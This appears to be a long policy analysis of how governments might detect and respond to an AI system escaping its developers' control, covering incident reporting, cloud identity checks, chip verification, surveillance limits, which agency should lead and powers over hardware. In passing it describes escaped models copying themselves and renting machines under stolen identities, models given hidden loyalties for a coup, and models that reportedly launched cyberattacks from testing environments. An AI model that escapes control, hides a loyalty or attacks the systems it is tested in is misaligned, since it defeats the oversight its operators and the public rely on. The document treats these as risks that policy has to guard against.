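Others object that a lasting surveillance state would itself be a catastrophe. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) adopt Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction. They also argue that AI surveillance gives states more knowledge of individuals and more power over them. On this view, anyone who accepts total monitoring because of a small chance of extinction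 must also weigh the small chance that the monitoring makes tyranny permanent.

Nobody has reliable figures for either chance, so this objection can't show that surveillance is the greater danger, but it does mean that more monitoring can't be assumed to be the cautious choice in every case. Bostrom's design has a further weakness when the threat is an AI system. It uses AI software to sort the recordings, and a hostile system that broke into the network could watch everybody, including the people trying to stop it.

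### Comparing the narrower designs

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These duties intrude very little on users, but they depend on the developer noticing the problem. Plans should therefore also provide for reports from victims, as the Hugging Face case shows.

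Officials can use compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers to ask for information. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold. A threshold exempts small firms, but it also misses small models that become dangerous through better methods, and it doesn't detect what a model does after training.

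Know-your-customer rules would extend monitoring to people who rent computing power, much as banks check the identities of account holders. BTW Media's *New U.S. regulations on cloud enterprises know your customer* reports that Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, told Reuters the aim was to address a gap in export controls, because foreigners could use restricted chips in American data centres.

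In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of certain large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS*, 2024). These were models with capabilities that someone could use in cyberattacks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that providers would have to decide whether a customer might be training one.

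Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would have to report if it knew of such a transaction or was aware of a high probability of one, and that officials could infer awareness from wilful blindness. This would stop providers from avoiding the duty by staying ignorant, but it would also give nervous providers a reason to inspect their customers' work closely or to report far too much.

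The rule seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policies, listed it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which used a copy from March 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a guide from VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, still treated it as unfinished in 2026. A U.S. House bill drafted in 2026 would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers and determine whether specified foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI.

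Both proposals aim mainly at foreign misuse, so they would detect a loss of control only by luck. Neither would cover an American company whose model escaped, and both focus on training, whereas an escaped model has already been trained and needs machines to run on. It would make more sense for a loss-of-control plan to check the identity of any customer who rents a large amount of computing, whatever their nationality. An escaped system trying to rent machines would then need a convincing identity. It might steal one, but the theft would leave evidence for investigators.

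Chip verification is meant to reveal limited information about how AI chips were used and keep the rest private. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that software built into AI chips should occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would later examine a sample of the chips. The owner would have to produce a training history that explains the saved weights, and the inspectors would check parts of it without making the model or its data public. The system would not cover consumer devices.

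This design protects privacy much better than reading users' queries does. But it requires trustworthy chips and a record of where they all are, and Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company had already shipped six million of its latest processors. The design would also need changes to detect a loss of control. Shavit designed it to catch forbidden training, so a permitted model that began copying itself could pass the inspection.

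| Design | Whom it covers | Approximate scale | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Frontier developers | About six large American companies | Events that developers have noticed | Hidden events and copies outside the developer's systems |
| Compute thresholds | Developers of the largest models | Dozens of models | Size of the training run, perhaps safety tests | Capable small models and behaviour after training |
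| Cloud identity checks | People and companies that rent machines | Millions if every customer counts, far fewer above a high threshold | Identity, payment and amount of computing | Privately owned machines and stolen accounts |
| Chip verification | Owners of large groups of chips | Millions of chips but far fewer owners | Traces of training runs | Older chips, small clusters and permitted models that misbehave |
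| User monitoring | Everyone who uses a commercial service | Hundreds of millions of people | Questions and answers | Private copies and systems acting without a user |

A drafter can provide much of the necessary detection by combining incident reports with identity checks for the largest cloud customers. Developers and data centres can also watch for technical warning signs, such as a model reading its own weights, very large files leaving a secure network, or an agent creating accounts that nobody requested. These signs concern machines, so detecting them rarely requires anyone to read users' conversations. These measures would still miss a capable model running on private hardware. For that case, testing models before their developers publish the weights offers more protection than watching everyone who might have downloaded them.

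### The user-suspension clause

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that they or the secretary of Homeland Security identify as risky. The risk could be a covered incident, which is the bill's trigger for a shutdown order, or "a violation of law or the terms of service".

Breaking a company's terms of service doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has lost control of an AI system. These terms are private contracts that companies can rewrite, and they often forbid harmless things such as sharing a login. A user who breaks them might be misusing a system that is working as its developer intended. The clause applies even when there is only a risk of a violation.

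Like any order under the bill, a suspension would require a covered incident and would have to be proportionate. Because of these limits, a judge might well reject an order against someone who had nothing to do with the incident. But the clause doesn't require the person to be connected to the incident, and an assistant's unauthorized change to a safety setting could count as an incident. An official could therefore use a minor software failure to act against a troublesome user.

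The words "use pattern" could affect many more people. To suspend everyone who uses a model in a certain way, a company has to search its customers' activity. The pattern might be requests to help a model copy itself, but the bill's wording would also cover requests for help organising an unlawful protest. Companies already run some searches like this to enforce their own rules, but the bill would let a cabinet secretary choose what they look for.

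The secretary could also subpoena documents. Existing privacy law might protect some conversations, but the bill adds no protection. Only the company could appeal or petition against a suspension, and it might not bother to do so for one customer.

Congress could delete the second half of the clause without weakening the response to an escaped system. The clause's defenders could argue that people sometimes cause a loss of control, for example by telling an agent to spread and resist shutdown, but such a person would pose a risk of a covered incident, which the first half already addresses. Congress could also require evidence that the account is helping to cause or continue the incident, and give the user a quick appeal.

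### What happened to the telephone-records programme

Governments have tried mass monitoring for rare threats before. After September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. It relied first on orders from President Bush and, from May 2006, on section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

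The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) is the best public account of the NSA's bulk collection of call records. The board is an independent federal agency whose members saw classified evidence. Certain telephone companies had to send the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records showed the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Most of the calls were entirely within the United States. The NSA kept the records for five years.

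Before analysts could search the database for a telephone number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the number was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then look at the number's contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If each number had 100 contacts that no other number shared, a single search could reach a million numbers.

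The board found "minimal value" in the programme and couldn't identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The programme sometimes helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection, but the board doubted that this justified collecting everyone's call records.

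The evidence on mission creep is more mixed than critics of surveillance sometimes suggest. The board warned that the database could tempt officials to find new uses for it, but found no evidence that they had used it to harass or blackmail anyone. It attributed the rule violations mainly to the programme's size and technical complexity.

The expansion happened earlier, when officials decided what to collect. They used a power to obtain records relevant to an FBI investigation to give the NSA records of almost everyone's calls, including future ones. Three of the board's five members concluded that the statute didn't allow this. The other two, quoted in Just Security, considered the government's reading reasonable. Congress twice extended section 215 while the programme was running, but the public didn't learn of the programme until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in June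 2013. The court that supervised it didn't publicly explain its legal reasoning until that August.

Officials could broaden an AI law in the same way. Given a seemingly narrow power to collect data "relevant to a loss of control," they could argue that every user's conversations are relevant because any of them might contain an early sign. The resulting database would reveal more than telephone records do, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages.

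The programme took years to end. Congress replaced bulk collection in 2015 with a narrower system in which telephone companies kept the records and the government requested those linked to specific targets. FCW, a publication about government technology, reported that the government still obtained more than 434 million call records in 2018 by targeting 11 people, although some were duplicates. A later report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put the system's cost at more than $100 million over three years. The NSA had repeated trouble with inaccurate data and stopped using the system.

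The legal authority expired on March 15, 2020. It remained in force for investigations that had already begun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. The digital rights group EFF noted that two federal appeals courts had found the original programme likely illegal, and warned that Congress could revive the authority, as it had after a short lapse in 2015.

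NSA surveillance is an imperfect comparison for AI monitoring. The NSA was looking for unknown people among hundreds of millions, while a loss-of-control plan can begin with a few companies and their models. This is a good argument for monitoring developers and machines, but not for monitoring users, because investigators would again be searching a huge population for something very rare.

### Limits a drafter can write

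The law should define the purpose of monitoring in terms that officials can't easily stretch. It could permit monitoring only to find a system that its operators can't reliably stop or correct, and list the technical signs that officials may collect. It should separately forbid bulk collection of users' conversations, because a general requirement that data be "relevant" won't prevent it. Officials shouldn't be able to use the data for tax, immigration or ordinary criminal cases. An exception for an immediate danger to life would be reasonable, provided officials report each use to a court.

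Investigators have a reason to keep old logs, because a hidden copy of a model might become active months after an escape. The drafter can set different retention periods for system logs and user conversations. Developers might keep records of file transfers and access to weights for a year, but delete user conversations copied for safety checks after 30 days unless they relate to an identified incident. Companies should hold the records, which would make it harder for an agency to search everything at once. However, a year of logs would attract thieves, and the oversight board opposed making telephone companies keep extra records for the government's convenience.

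Officials should need a warrant before they read an identifiable user's conversations or ask a company to search for a pattern of use. In an emergency they could act first and go to a judge within 48 hours. Judges will need to hear from someone besides the government. Former members of the court that approved the telephone programme told the board that they were comfortable hearing only the government's side on individual requests, but would have benefited from opposing arguments about whole programmes. The board proposed a panel of security-cleared private lawyers to make those arguments, and an AI law could create a similar panel.

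An outside audit requires an auditor with staff and access. The oversight board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, so the telephone programme ran for more than four years without its scrutiny. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members and left it without a quorum again. An AI law could suspend the government's monitoring powers whenever the auditor can't function, which would give an administration that wanted to keep those powers a reason to fill the seats.

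The auditor should publish how many real incidents the monitoring found, how many people it wrongly flagged and how much it cost. If, over several years, the monitoring finds nothing that incident reports would have missed, the power to use it should lapse. This test is difficult to apply because the incidents are rare, and even useful monitoring may find nothing for a long time. Regular drills can help, with testers staging an escape to see whether anyone notices.

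Current American policy contains few of these limits. Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary process for testing advanced models and a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. Biometric Update reports that the order sets no binding privacy rules and gives the clearinghouse no independent oversight. A presidential memorandum issued three days later forbids the use of national security AI for unlawful surveillance, but it gives people no right they can enforce against the government. Only Congress could create such a right that a later president couldn't withdraw with another memorandum.

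## Choosing which agency is in charge

A loss-of-control plan has to name one body to receive warnings, judge them and direct the response. The choice matters because limits on monitoring work only if someone outside the monitoring agency can check that officials follow them, which is much easier with some agencies than others. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the job to Homeland Security, a civilian department, but the Trump administration has put intelligence and defence officials in charge of much of its work on AI.

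### What a security agency changes

Intelligence agencies keep most of their information secret because publishing it could reveal how they got it. In an AI emergency, they could also withhold the logs and test results that outside researchers need to check their conclusions. Secrecy could hinder the response too, because most engineers who run data centres have no security clearance, and getting one can take months. An agency might tell them to isolate a system without being able to explain what signs to look for.

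Clearances also let a government decide which experts can take part in an argument. In 1949 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges. He could still speak in public but could no longer read the secret evidence. An AI researcher who doubted an official finding of loss of control could lose access to the evidence in the same way.

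A company that contests a finding based on secret evidence has a similar problem, because a judge may read the evidence in private while the company's lawyers cannot answer it. Some companies still win, as the phone maker Xiaomi did in 2021. In January of that year, the US Defense Department labelled Xiaomi a Chinese military company, partly because of its investments in 5G and AI and an award to its founder. The label would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares, but a federal judge blocked the ban in March, and the department dropped the label in May.

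Security agencies also have goals that compete with safety. The NSA protects American government systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons both to report a flaw in widely used software and to keep it secret. According to press reports, the agency exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company. Hackers published the NSA's tool in April 2017, and a month later attackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted hospitals across England. A model that finds such flaws would create the same conflict, because some officials would want to use it when others wanted to switch it off. The Pentagon is also a customer of frontier developers, and this year it had a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Anthropic's models.

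These agencies have resources that a new civilian office would take years to build, but they can lend secure rooms and share analysts' findings without being in charge. They have secure buildings and isolated networks where staff could examine a dangerous model, and the NSA has run a round-the-clock operations centre since 1973. The NSA might also be able to watch what copies of a model were doing on a server in a hostile country, where a civilian regulator could do little more than write to the owner.

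### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cyber agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

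The NSA's director makes the determination. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of Homeland Security's cyber agency, but none of them has a veto. The director sets the threshold, though the wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director also names each model. The order provides no appeal, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

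Developers can then join a voluntary framework and ask the government whether a model they are developing meets the designation. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order gives officials no power to block that release. It also rules out reading this part of the text as authority for a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

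An obvious criticism is that a model could receive the designation even if its developer declines to join the programme. Once the model is on sale, the NSA could test it as any customer could, and the order doesn't require the developer's consent for the designation. A public designation could frighten off customers or foreign governments, while a secret one could influence other departments without the developer knowing.

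Supporters can answer that the designation imposes no duties. A company may still build and sell a covered model, and the designation mainly helps officials identify which models deserve their attention. They can also defend the secrecy, since a public benchmark would let developers train a model to score just below the threshold.

American courts generally review an agency's decision only if it has legal effects, so a company may be unable to challenge a label that has none. Xiaomi could sue because its label came with a ban. Such a label could also acquire effects later, just as the threat of new export controls now pressures companies to follow the voluntary process. A fairer order would give the developer notice and an unclassified summary of the reasons, and let experts with security clearances review the finding.

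The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the benchmark and the framework. Leicht, writing after the Hugging Face breach, reports that the administration refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models. He describes the result as secret guidance on who may use the best systems. The refusal makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the order is in operation or whether the NSA has designated any models.

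### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a much broader role by naming him to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, had held the intelligence job only since August. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

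Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays a Wall Street Journal account of the task force's charter. Under the charter, the task force is to review AI risks and how hacks and breaches are currently reported, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Officials told the Journal that risks would still be managed mainly through industry. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

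Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15. If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end on February 12, 2027. The White House can extend the work or transfer it to an agency, so a temporary body led by an intelligence official may help choose which agency takes permanent charge of American AI policy.

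Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes how its leaders divided the work:

| Leader | Usual job | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the task force; jointly leads work on the companies' voluntary accord |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the government's personnel office | Critical infrastructure |
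| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist and presidential adviser | Risk study |

Michael's task matters most for loss-of-control planning, because he is to review and develop ways for developers to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". An escaped model could fall under any of these except perhaps jailbreaks. But a developer might hesitate to admit a serious failure through a system designed by the Pentagon, which buys its products. Kupor's task is also an odd fit, because his office manages federal employees and has no obvious expertise in hospitals or power grids.

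The task force is less military than its leadership suggests. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting and plans to consult civil liberties advocates. Gold (2026) found in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington. Sacks's involvement also shows that security leadership doesn't keep industry out. Kupor, too, came to government from a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

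By early December the White House had released accounts of the task force's meetings but not the main report. The most concrete results concern the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 that by the end of the month they would announce a process for internal controls to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, but the government can't enforce any of these dates.

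### Cyber defence and competition are different purposes

Little of this work began as planning for a loss of control. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and the order does not mention a system escaping its operators. Leicht says Bessent became involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to American dominance.

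Competition is also a prominent part of the task force's purpose. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Justice Department has created a separate task force to coordinate its own cases and its dealings with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes an October 13 founding memo on misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies, which are all cases of people using AI to do harm.

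A plan for cyber defence can miss a loss of control. The order's benchmark measures what a model can do to computer systems, but a loss of control also depends on whether the model follows instructions. An obedient model that is very good at hacking would get the label, but a weaker model that resisted shutdown might not. The 30-day access period can also miss a loss of control because it comes shortly before release. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, for example, could have escaped before the period began.

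Competition can conflict with safety. An official who believes the country must be first will see every day of a shutdown as a day lost to China. That official might still order a shutdown, but would have a reason to wait for stronger evidence.

Critics predict that loss-of-control plans will put security agencies in charge of AI. American security agencies have gained influence over AI, but mainly because of worries about cyberattacks and China, so their gains are weak evidence that loss-of-control plans cause such a shift. They do suggest that any loss-of-control plan the White House writes now could end up with the same agencies. The task force's risk study already covers "model control and accountability", which is broad enough to include a loss of control.

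### Leicht's argument in *Locked Down*

Leicht accepts that governments will bring advanced AI under much tighter control and thinks they have good reasons to, a position he calls "optimistic fatalism". States have absorbed earlier military technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, and he expects them to do the same with AI. His exception is encryption, which American officials tried to restrict in the 1990s but found hard to contain. AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres, huge investments and the goodwill of the government. A state could also use its most advanced AI to monitor chips and keep everyone else behind.

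In the process he describes, officials can gain control without a dramatic seizure. They tell a developer that they would like to be involved in a decision, and the company agrees, partly for fear of something worse. Officials stopped Anthropic from letting more organisations into Project Glasswing, its programme for using advanced models in cyber defence. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA would see new models first, and its officials could delay a release by taking longer over their tests, without having to forbid it.

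Leicht attributes the restrictions to cabinet officials with little background in technology policy who act on one narrow worry at a time, not to a plot. Restrictions tend to start as overreach, and officials soften them after complaints but rarely remove them. Opponents can win the public argument and still fail to stop a restriction. Sacks fought the original version of the June order but, according to Leicht, secured only a small delay and a shorter review period.

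Leicht's remedies would spread power among several institutions. Inside the executive branch, he would keep civilian agencies involved, especially the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. He thinks it was close to disappearing before officials realized they needed its expertise. He also wants protection for whistleblowers, including those on defence projects, and an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. That board can subpoena evidence about a plane crash but can't regulate airlines, so it has less reason than a regulator to hide past mistakes. A public account of an AI incident would make it harder for an intelligence agency to be the only interpreter of the evidence.

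He wants Congress to soon pass the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that provides for independent organisations to evaluate AI systems. He hopes a market of outside evaluators will become better than the NSA at testing models, so that officials can no longer justify taking over the work by claiming to be more competent. The research groups METR and Redwood Research have already investigated the Hugging Face breach.

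His hopes for evaluators are reasonable for questions about how a model behaves. They are less convincing for questions that depend on intelligence about foreign governments, because no private group can match the NSA's. Evaluators also need access to models. If developers grant it as a favour and pay for the tests, evaluators may avoid findings that would lose them the next contract. A law could give evaluators a right of access and require that someone other than the developer choose them.

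*Locked Down* is in some tension with Leicht's 2025 essay on self-fulfilling prophecies, because he now forecasts much tighter state control himself. He tries to limit the damage by not describing the most extreme outcomes. But his remedies, a civilian agency and an independent investigator, would be useful even if the security agencies never sought more control.

He thinks safety advocates and people who want faster AI development could support these remedies together. Safety advocates fear that a secretive agency would give up caution under political pressure to deploy AI, while the others fear that it would undervalue AI's benefits. They would probably disagree about how strict the outside tests should be, but both groups have a reason to keep the results public.

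### Whether state control could help a small group seize power

Leicht warns that concentrated control over AI could become entrenched, and other researchers have described how this might lead to a coup. Seizing power has usually required many people to cooperate. In August 1991, the head of the KGB, the Soviet defence minister and other officials declared a state of emergency and detained President Mikhail Gorbachev. The plot collapsed within three days, partly because officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

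Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, hackers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to carry out an illegal order. The danger grows if the systems obey one person instead of the law, if someone has hidden such a loyalty in them, or if a small group has capabilities that nobody else can use. Secret state control makes each of these conditions harder for outsiders to notice and reduces the number of organisations a plotter would have to win over.

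Current AI can't replace an army, so this argument concerns future systems. It also applies to private companies, because a chief executive with sole control of a very powerful model could misuse it too. Government oversight is one of the main protections against such misuse. The argument therefore supports dividing control between several bodies rather than favouring companies over governments.

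A loss-of-control plan can separate the power to stop an AI system from the power to use it. An agency that orders a shutdown shouldn't take custody of the model's weights, since it could then run the model in secret. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would keep the weights. Drafters could also require an independent inspector to confirm that nobody restarts the model without permission, and forbid officials from using a suspended model for intelligence or military work.

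Even a power that only stops systems could help a plotter, who might switch off every model except the government's own. The plan should therefore cover state-run systems, including military ones, and let someone outside the military investigate them. Security agencies would object that a shutdown could weaken the country's defences during an attack. A second senior official could be allowed to delay a shutdown during an attack, but be required to tell a congressional committee at once.

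### The British AI Security Institute

An institution can adopt the language of security while staying in a civilian department, as Britain's AI Safety Institute did. The government set it up in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. They also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which worried researchers who study the harms AI already causes.

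The institute nevertheless remained in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It works with the intelligence services but isn't part of them. It still publishes research, including tests of whether models can copy themselves without human help, which are directly relevant to loss of control. The new name probably changed what it studied more than who could read the results.

Britain's example only partly applies to other countries. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and can't order anyone to shut one down, so it has faced less temptation to abuse its power than an agency with emergency powers would. Testing by a civilian body can also be unsafe. Leicht mentions that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's testing environments. A civilian body that handles dangerous models needs the kind of isolation that intelligence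 agencies already have.

The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations deal with serious cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, but it publishes much of its advice and works openly with companies. Security agencies can be more open than their critics expect when the government gives part of the agency a public job. The centre still reports to an intelligence director, though, and outsiders can't see the secret information behind its advice.

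### Three arrangements compared

A drafter can put a security agency in charge, give the job to a civilian agency alone, or have a civilian agency lead with help from a security agency.

| | Security lead | Civilian lead | Civilian lead with security support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast from the first hour, but secrecy can delay instructions to companies | Slow at night or in a large crisis unless it has permanent staff | Fast if one official decides and the agencies have practised together |
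| Expertise | Strong on cyberattacks, spies and foreign networks | Strong on testing and inspection if it can hire specialists, weak on secret intelligence | Covers both, if the security agency shares what it knows |
| Openness | Low, with few outsiders able to check a finding | High, apart from commercial secrets | High for decisions, lower for the intelligence behind them |
| Risk of capture | Military or intelligence goals may displace safety | Industry may influence an agency that depends on its staff and information | Both risks remain, but each agency can expose the other's failures |

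The best default is for a civilian agency to lead with support from a security agency, because the security agency can then contribute its facilities and intelligence without controlling what the public learns. It makes more sense for the security agency to lead when a foreign state has stolen a model or is running it on its own servers. For these cases, the plan can let the civilian head hand the security agency a specific task, such as tracking the stolen copies, for a fixed period. The civilian agency should still decide what happens to the developer's service at home.

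This arrangement can fail without any change to the plan if the security agency controls the evidence, because its advice will be hard to reject and the civilian head may approve whatever it recommends. The plan should require a written assessment that the civilian agency's own cleared specialists can question, along with an unclassified version for the company. A short deadline for advice would stop disputes between the agencies from delaying an urgent order.

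Funding may matter more than any of these rules. Homeland Security's cyber agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. If a civilian agency has too few staff to respond to a warning overnight, it will have to pass the warning to a security agency, which will then be in charge during the most critical hours.

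## Powers over computing hardware and developers' property

Whichever agency takes charge of responding to an AI loss of control will have to deal with the computing hardware. Critics fear that it will seize the hardware, but people use "seizing compute" to describe five different acts, only some of which give the government anything it can use.

### Five acts that people call seizure

A shutdown order requires the owner to stop running a system, but the owner keeps the machines and can switch them back on when the order ends. Disabling hardware by cutting network cables, locking chips or removing them from their racks goes further, because the owner can't restart the system alone. Preserving the weights means keeping a sealed copy of the model as evidence for investigators. Under compelled priority use, the owner still runs the data centre but must serve the government before other customers.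 If the state takes ownership, the chips or the model become public property.

Responders to a runaway system nearly always need to shut it down and preserve its weights. They may also need to disable hardware, for example when the operator refuses to act or the system controls the software meant to switch it off.

Priority use is harder to rule out, because officials hunting for copies of a model might want thousands of chips to run trusted AI systems that search networks or repair software flaws. But they could rent those chips elsewhere, and investigators would want the original machines left alone. Military projects have a much steadier need for chips. Taking ownership adds almost nothing to containment, since it doesn't make a chip safer. If an owner has gone bankrupt or disappeared, a court can appoint a custodian.

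### What a president can take without Congress

The leading American case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his constitutional powers because no statute authorised the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3, less than two months after the order.

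Judges often use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" and the result depends heavily on circumstances.
- If the act conflicts with what Congress has decided, openly or by implication, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb".

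Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize property, and Truman hadn't followed them. He also suspected that the framers of the Constitution had left out a general emergency power because "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

No federal statute was written for seizing AI data centres, so a seizure today would probably fall in the zone of twilight unless officials could fit it under an older law. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order would move into the strongest category, but a takeover of the same machines would not. The owner could argue that Congress had chosen to let officials stop AI systems but not seize them.

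That argument could fail. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let a president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran without express authority, partly because Congress had passed related laws and accepted similar settlements before. A judge could likewise read a shutdown law as allowing officials to use the machines, so a drafter who doesn't want that should prohibit it in the law.

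### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest to giving presidents power over chips. Title I lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so these powers extend well beyond weapons. The government pays for what it orders, and Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular prices and terms.

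The Act once included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A 1948 statute still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits computing time poorly.

Officials might try to use the DPA to idle a data centre, since Commerce's allocation rules allow orders that prohibit the use of a facility. The War Production Board set a precedent in 1942 when it used wartime priority powers to close gold mines, but it wanted the miners and machinery for more useful metals. Idling a data centre because its model is dangerous would free nothing that defence production needs, and a court might decide that such an order is too far from the Act's purpose.

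In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date of most Defense Production Act (DPA) powers to September 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. The powers had lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably place new orders under existing ones. A plan that relies on the DPA should therefore account for a possible lapse.

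A House bill would extend most of the powers for five years and add conditions to Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar presidents from controlling the general civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, though a president could add up to 180 days after reporting to Congress that national defence required it. This limit would restrain a president who tried to ration AI chips indefinitely, but it wouldn't stop an order aimed at one company.

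### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that this rule covers movable goods as well as land, so officials who physically take a crop must pay for it. The same reasoning should apply to computer chips.

The government must also compensate owners for temporary takeovers. During the Second World War, the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that compensation should cover the lost value of the laundry's customer routes as well as rent for the plant. A cloud company whose customers left during a government takeover could make a similar claim.

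The government can often close a business without compensating its owner. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused compensation to owners of gold mines that the government had closed in 1942, because it had neither occupied nor used the mines. Courts now usually weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, so a long shutdown might still require payment. The government might also owe nothing for hardware it destroyed in an extreme emergency. In 1952 the Court denied payment for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had demolished to keep them from the Japanese, but it might not extend a wartime rule to AI.

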